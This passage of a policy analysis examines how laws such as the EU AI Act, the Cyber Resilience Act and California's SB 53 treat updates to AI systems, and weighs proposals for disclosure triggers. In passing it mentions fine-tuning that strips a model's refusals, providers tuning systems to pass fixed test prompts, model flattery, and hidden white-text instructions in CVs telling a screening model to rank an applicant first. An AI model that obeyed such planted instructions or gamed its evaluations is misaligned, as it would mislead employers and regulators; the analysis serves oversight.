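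The regulation also provides for a software identification number tied to the approval. The number changes when software relevant to the approval changes, and inspectors can read it from the car. This lets them link a car in use to its assessment. Abraham and Bucknall could not find a comparable link at any AI provider. The system still depends on the manufacturer to recognise which updates matter. The United States does not apply the regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own cars, and the regulator acts afterwards, through recalls like those of Tesla and Waymo.

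The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes security updates compulsory. It covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to apps, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers must generally support a product for at least five years, and they must fix vulnerabilities during that time, normally free of charge. They can limit the fixes to the newest version if customers can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for new equipment.

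AI providers, by contrast, generally do not fix old snapshots. The Act won't change this for most of them, because it mostly excludes cloud services that are not part of a product. It would cover a toy with a built-in language model as a product, so the toy's maker would have to keep its software secure. But the duty concerns cybersecurity, and a model that gives a child bad advice may have no security vulnerability.

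The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in much the same way as the AI Act, but its explanatory text has more detail on software. According to the recitals reproduced by Springlex (2024), adding a new input field could be a substantial modification, because it gives attackers something new to exploit. Bundling the new feature with a security fix doesn't exempt the manufacturer. CERRE describes draft guidance for judging an update by whether it opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The final version, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, includes 67 practical examples but is not legally binding.

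Separating fixes from features works well in cybersecurity, where a patch usually fixes a vulnerability and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. It works less well for retrained models because a fix for one behaviour can weaken another. A provider therefore can't show that an update reduces risk just by describing its purpose.

### General-purpose and frontier models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so regulators can't judge an update by whether it changes that purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission assumes the change is significant if the modification used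 more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the company can't estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the effort behind a change and not its effect. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes

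6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is less than a five-thousandth of even the lower threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²². Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Such a change would fall below the computing threshold, although the guidelines' mention of systemic risk might still cover it.

Developers that update their own most capable models can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign its safety chapter must report on a model's risks before release. They must update the report if they have good reason to think that its conclusions no longer hold, for example because of further training, or because of changes that leave the weights alone, such as new tools or more computing per answer. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new report before releasing the changed model. The code requires less work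 for models that are at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts as one. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one publish a report, though outsiders can compare each company's conduct with its own rule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Neither state requires the government to approve an updated model.

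### Do exemptions reward companies for leaving old systems alone?

When a new law treats a substantially modified product as a new one, it usually exempts unmodified products already on the market. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that reached the market before the new dates is exempt from most of the Act until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of system, not just the copies already sold. If a company sold one copy of its recruitment software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling new copies of the same design after that date.

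The Act's explanatory text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the exemption by the need for legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for people who use the systems. The exemption is also practical, because a company may no longer have the records to show how it trained an old model, and a sudden deadline for every existing system could overwhelm the assessors. Other laws make similar exceptions. For instance, the US Chip Security Act would mostly exempt chips that stay in the same overseas data centre.

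But the exemption can make a safety improvement very expensive. Suppose a company could correct a bias in its old recruitment software for €20,000 and save €60,000 in complaints and lost customers. If the correction counts as routine, the company gains €40,000 by making it. If it counts as a significant change, the company must also bring the whole product into line with the Act, which costs €300,000. The company would then lose €260,000 overall, so it leaves the bias in place.

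A fixed deadline weakens this incentive. If every old system had to comply within two years anyway, correcting the bias now would only mean paying the €300,000 two years earlier. At 5% interest, that costs about €28,000, so the company would still gain about €12,000 from the correction. The AI Act already sets deadlines for some older systems, as the table shows. The date for general-purpose models comes from the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

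| Already on the market | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems for private customers | After a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if unchanged |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of text, images, audio or video released before 2 August 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by 2 December 2026 |

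Nobody can yet measure the effect of the first exemption, because the high-risk rules have not begun to apply. The closest evidence comes from American coal-fired power stations. US law required new ones to install expensive pollution controls but exempted existing ones until their owners made a major modification. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that owners of the affected power stations invested less in them when the government began to enforce this rule more strictly, but found little sign that emissions changed. The study supports the claim that such rules discourage investment, but not the further claim that they cause more harm.

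AI products may also be harder to leave unchanged than power stations. Recruitment software built on a rented model has to change when the provider retires that model, often within a year or two. If regulators treat the replacement as a significant change, the software loses its exemption. A company that runs its own copy of an open model can keep the same design for as long as it likes, so the exemption favours the products that are already hardest to update.

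The most useful safeguard would be a clear rule that a correction which only reduces risk does not end the exemption. The Omnibus leaves some doubt about this, because its explanatory text allows sales to continue while the design "remains unchanged", then says that a significant change triggers the full rules. A cautious company might conclude from the first phrase that it should not change the design at all.

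### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark results or in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system fully again |
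| Drift | A measurable change in the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, a classifier, retrieval, routing, tools, the computing allowed per answer or the way the system splits text into tokens | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The capability and drift triggers depend on behaviour, so they can detect an important change in any layer. The component trigger needs no measurement, so it also covers changes that the tests miss.

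Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. They don't settle how large a change should set off each trigger, which depends on which behaviours people care about most. Providers could also tune their systems to respond consistently to the test prompts even as other behaviour changed. Changing the tests regularly, or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones, would make this harder but not impossible. The proposal works best for hosted models, because anyone can modify downloaded weights without telling the developer.

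Another objection is that the capability trigger treats updates that increase refusals the same as updates that reduce them. A new filter that blocks a dangerous jailbreak could require the same full evaluation as one that lets more requests through. If the provider had to finish the evaluation before deploying the filter, the jailbreak would keep working until then. Regulators could avoid this by letting providers tighten safeguards immediately and evaluate them afterwards, while requiring an evaluation before they loosen any. Under that rule, Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology classifier would have needed an evaluation in advance.

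Disclosure could also help attackers, who could use a log entry about a new jailbreak filter to decide where to probe. Delaying the entry briefly or describing the filter only in general terms would reduce that risk, but either would also make the log less useful to auditors.

### Proportional oversight

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* sorts updates by purpose. The article, published on the OECD's AI policy site, is based on research by the Future Society, a think tank. Updates that add capabilities or features, or bring a model to a new platform, would need a comprehensive risk assessment. Examples include letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet write longer answers and adding web search to Mistral's chatbot. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would need a simpler assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements.

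The proposal draws on 143 changelogs that five AI companies published between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security. The 61.1% figure is broad because it includes any update that made a model available to more people, such as the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. The 4.8% figure may be too low because companies choose what to announce in changelogs, and few providers flag safety changes there.

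Sorting updates this way would save effort, but a company can misjudge its own update. OpenAI expected the April 2025 change to GPT-4o to be minor, so it might have received a simplified assessment or none. The article uses GPT-4o's flattery to argue for closer oversight, and describes defining and measuring changes as the difficult part. Running a short set of behavioural tests on every update, including those the provider calls minor or safety-related, would help identify which ones need a full assessment.

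### Four changes under these rules

The table applies three of these approaches to changes in recruitment software that runs on a rented language model. The AI Act entries assume that the Act's high-risk rules are in force and that the provider did not plan the change.

| Change | EU AI Act | Three triggers | Proportional oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Probably routine if it only reduces risk | Component; capability if refusals change greatly | Encouraged |
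| Edited system prompt | Depends on the edit | Component; others if behaviour changes | Depends on the purpose |
| Lower numerical precision | Depends on the effect on accuracy | Drift or capability | Probably simple or none |
| New model behind an old alias | Probably substantial | Probably capability and drift | Comprehensive if it adds capabilities |

The software's provider might retrain a classifier that looks for hidden instructions in CVs, such as white text telling the model to rank the applicant first. This makes the system safer, but the new classifier could also reject more CVs with unusual formatting or from people writing in a second language. The provider should compare false alarm rates between groups before it treats the update as routine. SB 53 would probably not require a new report from the model's developer, because the model has not changed.

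Editing a system prompt to ask for shorter explanations is unlikely to matter legally. Editing it to have the model assess current employees for promotion changes the system's purpose, even if the edit is only one sentence long. A prompt can also turn a system that was not high-risk into one that is. If a company instructs a general office assistant to filter job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. A rule based on training compute would miss these changes, since editing a prompt uses none.

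**Lower numerical precision.** Rounding the weights may hardly change average accuracy but could reduce it for a small group of applicants. The AI Act would then require the provider to consider whether the system still complies. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger doesn't list precision, so only the behavioural tests would detect the change. Adding precision to the list would be a simple improvement, since Together AI already discloses it for each model.

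**A new model behind an old alias.** The model's developer makes the change, but the software company is responsible for the recruitment system. According to CERRE, the legal status of such a replacement is an open question and depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. A completely different model can change every ranking, so a new assessment seems justified unless the company planned for the replacement and set limits that the new model meets. If the replacement were a new frontier model, the developer would also have to publish a report under SB 53.

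If the software company calls an alias, the provider could replace the model without the company knowing, leaving its product unassessed. Pinning a snapshot gives the company time to assess the replacement before switching to it, but if the provider gives only 60 days' notice before retiring the snapshot, the company would need to have most of the tests ready before the notice arrived.
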